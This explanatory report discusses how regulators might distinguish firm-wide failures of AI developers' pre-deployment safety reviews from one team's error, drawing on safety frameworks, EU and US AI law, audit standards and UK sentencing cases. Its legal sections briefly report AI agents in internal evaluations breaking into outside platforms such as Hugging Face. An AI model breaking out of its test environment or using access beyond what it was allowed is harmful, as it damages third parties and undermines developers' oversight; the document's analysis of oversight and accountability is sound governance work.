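# Penalising company-wide failures of safety review at AI developers

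## What a pre-deployment safety review does and how it can fail

A pre-deployment safety review is the set of tests, assessments and approvals that an AI developer requires before it releases a model or uses it internally. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, carry out these reviews because a new model may be able to help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and they cannot know without testing it. The leading developers describe their reviews in safety frameworks, published documents that state which risks the company tests for, the thresholds at which it acts, and who decides. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities.

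When a safety review fails and a developer releases a dangerous model, a regulator or court has to decide whether one team made a mistake or the company's whole review system was at fault. The answer affects how heavily to punish the company and what to make it change. In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework already risks a fine, as Kodama and Chen explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026).

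### From thresholds to monitoring

Every step of the review is a safety control, meaning a step people take to prevent or detect a dangerous outcome. Examples include capability tests, isolated test environments, monitors and sign-offs. An invented developer, Larch, can illustrate how these steps work together.

Before anyone tests anything, the company has to fix how capable is too capable. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model counts as "High" in biology and chemistry once it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. At the level above, "Critical", it requires them during development as well, whether or not it plans a release. (These details come from version 2, of April 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite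 Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.)

A company may use different thresholds for harm in different documents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

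Most thresholds are expressed in words, though xAI has some numerical ones. It accepts a model for release if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark. When a threshold is expressed in words, someone has to translate it into test scores. OpenAI calls such a score an "indicative threshold", a result that the company has decided in advance to treat as a sign that the model may have reached the capability. Senior safety staff are usually responsible for this step. At OpenAI, a cross-functional group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group approves the accounts of possible harm that the thresholds are based on. Larch has set its threshold at 60 correct answers out of 100 questions about growing and handling a known pathogen.

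An evaluation team runs the capability tests. OpenAI tests a variant of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker may find a way round the model's refusals. It uses the strongest settings and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks), but still treats the score as a lower bound on what other people might get the model to do. The team starts with automated tests, and reviewers who want more evidence can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack by human experts. The team then writes up the results in a Capabilities Report.

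At Larch, the evaluation team tests two versions of its new model. The ordinary version refuses most of the pathogen questions and scores 18. The version without refusals scores 71, well over the threshold. An evaluator skips no test and hides nothing, but she saves the two result files under each other's names, so the report gives the score that counts as 18 instead of 71.

If the report had shown 71, Larch would next have tested the safeguards. The engineers who build the safeguards and red-teamers, whose job is to break them, usually do this work. For a model over a threshold, OpenAI compiles a Safeguards Report that sets out the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and an estimate of the remaining risk. Larch does none of this because its model appears to be safe, so one wrong file name has caused a second control to fail along with the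 first. The same could happen at a real developer, because OpenAI's framework allows its advisory group to recommend no further action when automated tests stay below their indicative thresholds.

An independent internal review comes next, and it is the best chance to catch the evaluator's mistake. The reviewers should be people who neither built the model nor ran the tests. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group does this work. It can recommend release, ask for further evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones. Anthropic sometimes uses outside reviewers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, under the version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026, a third party reviews Anthropic's published Risk Report if the model meets the very high bar for "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted.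 In April 2026, Anthropic also authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

An executive or a committee then decides. At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. In its governance framework, OpenAI also commits to recording why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes would invalidate that reasoning. An investigator will want that record because it shows what the decision-makers believed at the time. At Anthropic, the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report when the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what other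 developers' models already pose.

Developers can review a model's safety at several stages, not only before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one review before a model passes from research to use by employees and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues for a still earlier check, which would make structured safety documentation a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

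Once the model is in use, automated classifiers monitor it for suspect activity, and safety or security staff investigate what they flag. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern during training runs and tests in which its stronger models use tools. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a likely breach of a critical security boundary is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

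Monitoring can serve as a compensating control, a second control that limits the harm when the first one fails. Anthropic used the term in 2024 in a slightly wider sense, for the vetting of partners whose work needed changes to the standard safeguards. A compensating control is useful only if it still works when the first control fails. Larch's monitoring does not, because the company classed its model as harmless in biology and so monitors it only for fraud and spam, not for biological misuse.

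### Who checks the checkers

Banks and other large companies commonly divide this work into "three lines". The first line is the team that builds the product, which is responsible for the risk and makes the first checks. The second is a separate function, such as risk or compliance, which sets standards and challenges the builders' work. The third is internal audit, which checks a sample of past releases to see whether the other two lines followed the rules, but does not approve individual releases. Auditors report to the board so that managers cannot suppress their findings.

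AI developers fit this scheme loosely. At OpenAI, the research and product teams look like a first line and the Safety Advisory Group like a second, but the company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A third line is harder to find. OpenAI provides for outside audits of its security controls, and for legal and compliance reviews of whether its risk staff follow the governance framework. Neither of its two frameworks assigns an internal audit department to examine the safety review itself.

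Outsiders may be unable to tell who is responsible for even a single step of a review. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had given its work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the research leaders for each risk area reported to the company's head of safety. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) gives both accounts. An authority that wants to know who should have caught an error has to establish early who was responsible for each step.

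### One mistake, two companies

A control fails in its design if it would miss the problem even when everyone carried it out as written. It fails in its operation if people do not carry it out as written every time, or are not able to. OpenAI draws a similar distinction by making its Safety Advisory Group responsible for the "design, implementation, and adherence" of its framework.

Anthropic's review of its first year under its policy, published in October 2024, contains an example of each. The company finished one round of evaluations three days late, a small lapse in operation. In one risk area, it had also not designed its tests to establish the safety margin for further scaling that the policy mentioned, so the tests would have fallen short even if staff had followed instructions on time. Anthropic judged that the shortfalls posed minimal risk. This is the company's assessment of its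 own conduct, though it disclosed the shortfalls voluntarily.

Suppose that, in the case of the swapped files, Larch forbids any release without the signature of an independent reviewer or her deputy. Both work outside the product division and can open the raw results and stop a launch. The reviewer always checks the raw files and has caught two such mix-ups in the past year. She is ill on the day of the release. The head of the evaluation team, who also files the release papers, assumes that she signed the evening before. He does not ring the deputy, and the model ships.

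This is a team error, meaning a failure confined to one team that the company's other controls were able to catch or contain. The design was sound but failed in operation on one day.

In the other version, the reviewer is well and at work, but she has only a summary of the results. She finds the score of 18 odd because last year's weaker model scored 40, and she says so in a note. She has no right to see the raw files, and nobody outside the product division can delay a launch. The head of that division, whose bonus depends on the launch date, thanks her for the note and releases the model.

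In this case the evaluator makes the same mistake and the harm may be the same, but the failure is firm-wide because its cause lies in shared controls, incentives or decisions. The company would still have released the model even if everyone had followed the rules.

The distinction between design faults and lapses in operation does not always match the one between firm-wide failures and team errors. When a whole company ignores a sound rule, the lapse is in operation, but the failure is still firm-wide. If Larch's files showed that a third of its releases had gone out unsigned, or that the deputy's post had been empty for a year, the reviewer's illness would explain very little.

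Real arrangements also fall between the two versions. OpenAI's advisory group reviews the reports and all other relevant materials, but it cannot block a release; the framework states that it has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI (2025), in an update on its voluntary commitments, described the board's Safety and Security Committee as able to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. The people who study the evidence are therefore not the people who can act against the chief executive's wishes, and much depends on whether warnings reach the committee in time. A purely advisory reviewer can have an advantage. An executive who overrides written advice has made a decision that others can trace to him, whereas a reviewer with a veto may face pressure to settle things quietly. But this only works if somebody with the authority to intervene reads the advice before launch day.

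### Why the difference matters for punishment

Deterrence is one reason to punish the two versions of Larch differently, even if they do equal damage. A fine on a company works, if it works at all, by changing what its managers do next. In the first version, the managers had already paid for a competent reviewer and given her the power to block a release, so a very large fine might achieve little beyond better cover for sick leave. In the second, they protected the launch schedule by denying the reviewer that power, and the company gains from that choice with every release, including the many that harm nobody. Unless the penalty exceeds those gains, the company still profits from keeping the reviewer powerless.

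However, if a company pays less whenever it can blame one employee's mistake, it will look for an employee to blame, and it holds most of the evidence. The lighter penalty therefore makes sense only if the authority has examined the company's controls itself.

Fairness supports the same conclusion. Larch's directors are responsible for a review that nobody could enforce, and sacking the evaluator for the consequences would punish her for an arrangement she could not change. If the directors had set up a working review, they would be much less to blame. The company may still owe compensation to the people its model harmed, since the harm is separate from how much the company is to blame (its culpability).

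The right fix also depends on the cause of the failure. In the first version, Larch could add an automatic check on file names and a software lock that blocks any release without a signature. In the second version, these measures would stop another swapped file but not a faulty test or a test of the wrong model. Larch would also have to give someone outside the product division the raw results and the authority to stop a launch, and its executives would have to accept the delay when she used that authority.

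## Which legal duties cover the safety system itself

An authority has to show that Larch broke a legal duty before it can fine the company or order changes to its review. Many duties don't help much with this. If the law only forbids causing harm, the authority can't act until Larch's model has helped someone hurt people. If it only forbids false statements, the authority has no case as long as Larch never claimed that its reviewer could stop a launch. Only a duty to run a sound review, or at least to follow the review Larch has described, applies on the day of release whether or not anyone gets hurt.

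### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on "providers", the companies that develop general-purpose models and place them on the European market. Article 53 applies to all of them. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the article's main requirements as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. A company could meet all these requirements and still run a useless safety review.

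Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to threaten public health, safety or society on a large scale. The EU uses this term for a danger the model poses, not for a firm-wide failure. Kodama and Chen give the threshold as 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, unless the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, grants a waiver. Providers of such models must evaluate them, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They must also "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, including their sources, according to the text of the Article reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

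The duty to assess and mitigate under Article 55 applies even if no harm occurs, so a provider whose review could never have caught a dangerous capability has arguably already broken it. But the wording is too general to settle who should sign off a release or whether a reviewer must see the raw results.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives more detail. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to keeping their risk staff independent, giving them enough resources and letting employees challenge decisions about risk. Evaluators should get adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, a version with minimal guardrails, and the Code recommends allowing at least 20 business days for their evaluation before release. Outside evaluators must also test each new frontier model, unless it counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. Larch's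 second arrangement would be hard to reconcile with these commitments, since a reviewer who cannot open the results can hardly challenge a decision based on them.

The Code is voluntary, however, and breaking it is not an offence in itself. Under Article 55(2) of the EU AI Act, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard will be legally presumed to comply. A company that departs from the Code loses this way of demonstrating compliance, but the Commission would still have to establish a breach of the Act.

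*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories to the Code. Meta has not signed, so it must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets Article 55. Kodama and Chen quote guidelines in which the Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's own measures with those in the Code. The Commission also warns such companies to expect more requests for information.

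An investigator also has to check when the model reached the market. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, explains that the duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released on or after that date, while providers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office could not enforce any of these duties until August 2026.

### Models that cause harm during testing

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during an internal evaluation at OpenAI. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the agents ran on two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers unreleased models.

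The strongest reason for doubt in the Act's text is Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act as "product legislation" and saw no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing. Four members of the European Parliament went further and said that the Act does not apply to research or tests at all. One of them, Brando Benifei, led the Parliament's negotiations on the law, so his reading deserves some weight, though he was also arguing for new rules, which a gap in the old ones would help justify.

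However, Article 55 expressly includes risks that stem from a model's "development". The Commission told Soares that providers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run. One way to reconcile the two Articles is that once a company brings a model to market, it must answer for how it handled the risks during the model's development. This reading would still exclude a model the company never releases.

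The Commission's representatives have also described its position in different ways. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reports that spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Act can apply from the testing phase if a loss of control has consequences for the EU's internal market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an unnamed official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would become applicable if a model got out and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

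If the duties run from the start of training, Larch may break the law by testing a dangerous model in a badly isolated environment. On the official's account, Larch can run such tests without breaching the duties until something escapes, so the Commission cannot act on the defective safety system in time to prevent the harm.

The official's condition is also hard to find in the text. Article 2(8) withdraws the exclusion for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data. An agent that accidentally breaks into another company's servers is plainly outside the laboratory, but it does not easily fit that definition.

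Internal use is different from testing. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the exemption in Article 2(8) covers only the time before any deployment, whether to customers or to the company's own staff. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) partly supports this view. It explains that a model can count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Purely internal processes are excepted, unless the model has systemic risk. If Apollo is right, the Act would start to apply around the time of OpenAI's separate review before employees use a model. Apollo acknowledges some uncertainty about general-purpose models. In addition, "placing on the market" refers to the European market, so a developer whose staff use a model only in California could still dispute that the Act applies.

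Incident reports raise a similar problem. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company filed no formal report on an earlier incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

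The Commission may soon have to defend one of these readings. It is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). For now, its legal case is strongest if the model was already on the European market when the failure happened, and weakest if the company never released the model.

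### California and New York

California's SB 53 avoids most of this difficulty because it applies to developers once they have begun to train a frontier model (the threshold is 10^26 operations). Stricter duties apply to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework, which must cover the security of unreleased models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

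Under section 22757.15 of the California Business and Professions Code, a large developer is liable for a penalty if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a statement that the Act forbids as false or misleading, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The last of these comes closest to covering the safety system itself, and it applies even if nobody was harmed. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

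As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is quite similar to California's law. Kodama and Chen note that New York requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California generally gives them 15 days. New York's attorney general will enforce the act.

### When the developer writes the standard

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, which produces an odd result for the two versions of Larch. Suppose the company's framework accurately describes its review in each case. In the first version, the model shipped without the signature the framework required, so Larch broke its framework and the attorney general can sue, although this was only a team error. In the second, the reviewer read her summary and gave her advice as the framework provided, so Larch complied, although its whole review was unsound.

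A company with a better review is therefore more exposed to penalties, and any developer's lawyers can see this when they draft next year's framework. xAI's numerical limit is easy to check, and a release above it would be hard to explain. A promise to act when a model gives novices "meaningful" help leaves much more room for argument. A developer can also amend its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification for any material change within 30 days, so an authority has to establish which version was in force on the day of the release.

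It may also have to establish which document counts under SB 53. Many of OpenAI's more specific promises are in its *Preparedness Framework*, not its *Frontier Governance Framework*. If only the governance framework counts, a breach of the *Preparedness Framework* might not be punishable under the compliance clause, though a misleading public claim about it could be.

There are still good reasons to let developers write the standard. Testing methods change faster than a legislature can amend a statute, so a test written into law in 2025 might already be useless. Developers also know more about their models than the state does. Publishing the standard also puts some pressure on them to follow it. Before SB 53, a company that ignored its framework risked little more than embarrassment. Now outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its published framework, and California protects employees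 who report a breach to the authorities. A company that publishes an obviously weak review, like the second Larch, has at least told its customers, its rivals and the legislature what it is doing.

The attorney general has two other ways to challenge a weak framework. A framework that omits a required topic is not a "compliant document", so publishing it does not satisfy the law. It may also be misleading for a company to describe its advisory reviewer as an independent check on releases. But SB 53 mostly requires a developer to describe its approach to each topic, not to show that the approach is good enough. The law works best against a company that ignores its own sound rules, and may not work at all against one that has faithfully followed bad rules.

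### The proposed FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill sponsored by Representative Obernolte in the U.S. House of Representatives, would address this weakness directly. The text dates from 22 July 2026, and the bill is still a proposal.

Like SB 53, the bill would require large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. But a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the framework's contents and review those requirements every year, so developers would no longer set the whole standard themselves. How much this helped would depend on the regulations, because the bill's own list of topics, like California's, mostly requires developers to describe their practices.

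The bill would also give outsiders two roles. Every large developer would hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it had substantially complied with its framework. Illinois's SB 315 also provides for audits. The second Larch followed its rules, so it would pass an audit that checked only compliance. But the bill's auditor would also have to assess the company's internal controls in detail, including how it empowers the senior people who carry out the framework. The Larch reviewer's lack of authority ought to appear in that part of the report.

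The very largest developers, those that over three years had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development, would face a harder examination. They would have to retain a verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether the framework, governance and monitoring are *adequate*. The organisation would report at least every six months, identify any "material weakness" and recommend corrections. The bill expressly extends this review to the risks of internal use. If models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, the organisation would lose its licence unless it could show that it had found the weakness and proposed adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This gives the organisation a reason to record weaknesses in writing, and an authority could later use the report to show what the company knew.

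The "adequate" standard is hard to enforce. The bill defines adequate mitigation as enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Nobody can measure either well for a new model, so a developer could dispute almost any finding. It is much easier to prove that a developer broke a rule it wrote for itself. The bill keeps both approaches, which seems sensible because each catches failures the other would miss.

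### Older laws that may apply

Authorities can also use laws that predate AI, such as California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A breach of another statute can count as "unlawful", so a developer that breaches SB 53 by failing to follow its framework might face a second claim under this law. The attorney general, district attorneys and some city attorneys can bring such claims. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's own penalty, however, so a court would have to decide whether a breach of SB 53 can support these claims. Without a breach of another statute, they could argue that a poor safety review is "unfair", but Californian courts have not agreed on a single test for that word.

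The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC can act before harm occurs. In 2015 a federal appeals court let it pursue the hotel group Wyndham for weak data security, which is probably the closest precedent for treating a defective internal system as a violation. But hackers had already stolen customers' data from Wyndham, and those customers were plainly consumers, whereas the victims of a pathogen or a cyberattack may never have dealt with the AI developer.

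Public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, depends more heavily on whether something harmful has happened. In 2017 a California appeals court held former makers of lead paint liable because they had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing the danger. Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to extend the doctrine to an opioid manufacturer. Even under the California approach, a bad review that has not yet let anything dangerous through has not interfered with anyone's rights.

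A claim for harm can still lead a court to examine the safety system. Gori pointed out to Soares that, under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. If an AI model escapes, the question is whether it is enough that the developer did not want the escape, or whether someone should examine what the developer did to prevent it.

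### OpenAI's agreement with California

OpenAI has duties that no statute imposes on other developers. In 2025 it restructured its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the control of its nonprofit foundation. California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, could have opposed the plan but chose not to because of commitments OpenAI made in an October 2025 memorandum of understanding.

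Several of these commitments concern the safety review. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and oversees safety practices in developing and releasing models. It can require the company to reduce a risk, or even halt a release, where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. When directors of the for-profit company decide safety and security questions, they must consider the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.

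These terms go further than the compliance clause in SB 53. OpenAI would break the agreement if it took away the committee's power to halt a release, whatever its published framework said at the time and even if no model had hurt anyone. The second Larch would have had to change its review to sign such an agreement.

But the memorandum gives the committee a power without obliging it to use that power in any particular case. If members saw only reassuring summaries, or approved every launch, OpenAI could comply with the wording while its review failed. An authority would then have to show that the committee's oversight was only nominal, which is much harder than showing that there was none.

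### The duties compared

| Law | Duty | Is a defective safety system itself a breach? | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Keep technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content | No | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluate models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | Arguably yes, but its reach before release is in dispute | European Commission, through the AI Office |
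| EU Code of Practice | Keep voluntary commitments on evaluation, independence and resources | Not in itself, though a departure weakens the company's case under Article 55 | None of its own |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents, make no false statements about risk | Only if the company departs from its framework or the framework omits a required topic | California attorney general |
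| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to SB 53, with a more detailed framework and faster reports | Much as in California | New York attorney general |
| California Unfair Competition Law | Avoid unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | Possibly, if it breaks another law or a court finds it unfair | Attorney general, district attorneys, some city attorneys; private plaintiffs who lost money or property |
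| Federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Avoid deception and practices likely to cause substantial consumer injury | Possibly, if consumer injury is likely | FTC |
| Public nuisance | Avoid unreasonable interference with public rights | No | Mainly state and local authorities |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Follow a framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and submit to audits and, for the largest developers, checks of adequacy | More often than under SB 53, depending on the regulations | U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in |
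| OpenAI's 2025 agreement | Maintain a safety committee with power to halt releases | Yes, if the committee lacks the promised powers | California attorney general |

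## Telling a firm-wide failure from one team's error

An authority that has proved a breach still has to work out what kind of failure caused it, and the AI laws in force give it little help. SB 53, for example, ties the penalty to the severity of the violation but does not distinguish one team's error from a firm-wide failure. Auditors of American listed companies have long made a similar distinction when testing financial controls, as have judges in England and Wales when sentencing companies for endangering people. The auditors assess whether a company's controls could let a serious error through, while the judges assess how much the company is to blame. A regulator of AI developers needs to assess both, because a company can have dangerously weak controls without deserving much blame for them.

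### How auditors grade a weak control

The PCAOB's *AS 2201* is the American standard for these audits. (The PCAOB, or Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, oversees the auditors of listed companies.) It has three grades of weakness:

- A control deficiency exists when staff doing their normal work cannot prevent or detect errors in the accounts in time, because of how a control is designed or how it operates.
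- A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness but still deserves the attention of the people who oversee the company's financial reporting.
- A material weakness is a deficiency, or several together, that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement getting through. A misstatement is material if it is large enough to matter to investors.

One material weakness is enough for the auditor to conclude that the company's controls are ineffective, however good the rest of them may be.

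The severity of a control deficiency depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss an error and on how large that error could be, not on whether one has happened. A company can therefore have a material weakness and still publish accurate accounts for years, so auditors have to test the control itself rather than treat accurate accounts as proof that it works.

In the version of Larch where the reviewer saw only a summary, she could not have caught a swapped file when the dangerous model shipped, or a year earlier, when the company's models were harmless. An auditor using this approach would have recorded the weakness in that earlier year. Harm still counts as evidence. If auditors find a material misstatement that the company's own controls would have missed, the standard treats this as an indicator of a material weakness.

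Auditors must also consider compensating controls, but a second control only helps if it is precise enough to catch an error large enough to matter. Larch's monitoring for fraud and spam would not count as a control against a biological threat, but a monitor that reliably blocked questions about growing pathogens might. The regulator would then be dealing with a less severe weakness.

The version of Larch in which the reviewer fell ill is hard to grade. The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective without working every time, and this reviewer had caught two mix-ups in a year. However, nothing prevented the head of the evaluation team from filing the release papers without the reviewer's signature, so a release could skip review whenever she was away. An auditor might reasonably call this a significant deficiency. The board should hear about it and fix it, but it does not mean the whole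 review process is ineffective.

The standard does not transfer perfectly to AI, because accounting errors are measured in dollars and there is no agreed unit for a model's danger. A regulator could treat a failure as material if it might lead to the release of a model that exceeds one of the company's own thresholds but lacks the required safeguards. That would be workable, though it would favour companies that set high thresholds.

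### How judges grade blame

Under British health and safety law, a company can commit an offence by exposing people to a risk, whether or not anyone gets hurt. The Sentencing Council, which writes guidance for courts in England and Wales, has a guideline for these offences that took effect in February 2016. Judges first place the company at one of four levels of culpability and then assess the harm, including how serious it could have been and how likely it was. They use both to find a starting fine. The Court of Appeal's *Whirlpool UK Appliances Ltd v R* (2017) gives the figures for a large organisation, meaning one with a turnover of at least £50 million, in a case where death or serious injury was possible but unlikely:

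| Culpability | What it covers | Starting fine |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The company did not fall far short of the proper standard, for example because its failings were minor and happened as an isolated incident | £35,000 |
| Medium | The company had systems in place but did not sufficiently follow or implement them | £300,000 |
| High | The company fell far short of the standard, or there was a "serious and/or systemic failure" to address risks | £540,000 |
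| Very high | The company broke the law deliberately or flagrantly disregarded it | £1 million |

The starting fine for a serious or systemic failure is thus about 15 times that for an isolated incident with the same risk of harm. When culpability and harm are both at their worst, the starting fine is £4 million, with a range of £2.6 million to £10 million, according to the British Safety Council's *Sentencing for health and safety offences*. For companies far above the £50 million mark, amendments in force since June 2025 make it clearer that judges must consider fines outside these ranges, as the British Safety Council's *Updated sentencing guidelines could see fines ‘significantly increase’* explains.

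The Court of Appeal gave an earlier justification for the gap in a case against the rail contractor Balfour Beatty. It held that when a breach comes from one person's negligence and reflects no fault in the management, the system or the training, a deterrent sentence would be inappropriate and the fine should be "smaller by an order of magnitude" than for a systemic failure.

Lawyers disagree about what "systemic" means. Gowling WLG, a law firm that advises companies on how to avoid a finding of systemic failure, says prosecutors argue that a single missing risk assessment is enough, because assessing risks is part of the system the law requires. The firm replies that every missing assessment would then count as high culpability. It also points out that the guideline refers to "risks", in the plural, "within the organisation". To the firm's knowledge, courts have found systemic failure only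 where the weakness was widespread. This is a defence lawyer's reading, but if the prosecutors were right, the lower levels of culpability would seem to have no purpose.

Judges have also used "systemic" loosely. In the Whirlpool case, the Court of Appeal described "systemic failings" as a significant cause of a man's death, although the company's culpability was low. An AI regulator that used the word without defining it would face the same argument.

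An isolated incident can also be very blameworthy. The Court of Appeal's *Exolum Pipeline System LTD v Health And Safety Executive* (2024) concerned a fuel company that suspected a leak in March 2018 and sent workers to dig down to a temporary clamp on the pipe. Its policy was to reduce the pressure and switch to a less volatile fuel whenever it suspected a leak. Senior staff decided to do neither, so the pipe kept carrying petrol at high pressure. The next morning a contractor found pure petrol in a vent beside the clamp. A few hours later the project manager phoned to report a strong smell and a probable leak, and the company told him to keep digging.

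Nobody was hurt. The trial judge first rated culpability as medium, because the company had good systems but had not followed them, then raised it to high because the company had failed to act on warnings. The Court of Appeal agreed about the culpability but cut the fine from £2.3 million to £1.5 million, partly because this was "an isolated instance of a serious misjudgement by an otherwise responsible company". An AI regulator could likewise limit the penalty if it found that the rest of the company's controls were sound, without excusing the people who ignored a warning.

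### Six questions for a regulator

The audit standard and the sentencing cases together suggest six questions. No existing AI law contains this combined list, and a regulator that used it would be exercising its own judgement.

1. How many teams, models and releases did the failure affect? A fault that appears in three unrelated teams is unlikely to come from one evaluator's habits.
2. How many independent controls failed? Two controls are independent if a fault in one does not make the other fail as well.
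3. How long did the failure last? The sentencing guideline treats letting a breach continue for a long time as a sign of high culpability, and each month gives managers another chance to notice.
4. Did anyone raise a warning, and who received it? A warning that stayed within the team suggests something different from one that reached an executive who ignored it.
5. Does one common cause explain the failures? If so, the regulator needs to know whether the cause belonged to one team or to the company.
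6. Should another control have caught the error? If a working control normally would have, the failure looks like a team error. If no such control existed, or it could never have worked, the failure looks firm-wide.

The last question should carry the most weight because it follows from the definition of a team error. The number of releases and the length of time are easier to establish but are weaker evidence of a firm-wide failure. The Court of Appeal's ruling on the rail operator Network Rail in *R v Sellafield Limited* (2014) is an example. Inspectors had assessed a level crossing with poor visibility four times in nine years. One of them concluded in 2003 that it was unsafe, yet nobody installed a telephone for drivers to check whether a train was coming. In 2010 a train hit a car there and gravely injured a ten-year-old boy. The court described the failures as serious and persistent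 but placed them "at lower operational levels", having seen no evidence of specific failures by senior management.

If no warning reached the executives, they may be less to blame, but the company may have had no way to get warnings to them. In a case about an English castle, a consultant's 2003 report had questioned whether a bridge needed side barriers during normal opening hours. Nobody showed the report to the castle's health and safety officer or to his manager, and the officer conceded that this was a serious systemic failure, according to the judgment published by The National Archives. An AI developer has the same problem if its evaluators cannot reach the people who decide on a release, even if no executive knew about the danger.

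The regulator should also be wary of the company's answers. Reason, Carthey and de Leval's *Diagnosing "vulnerable system syndrome"* (2001) drew on accident investigations in several hazardous fields and described organisations that blame front-line staff, deny weaknesses in the system and single-mindedly pursue production and financial targets. These habits reinforce one another. For example, a company that blames an evaluator has no reason to examine the launch schedule she was working to.

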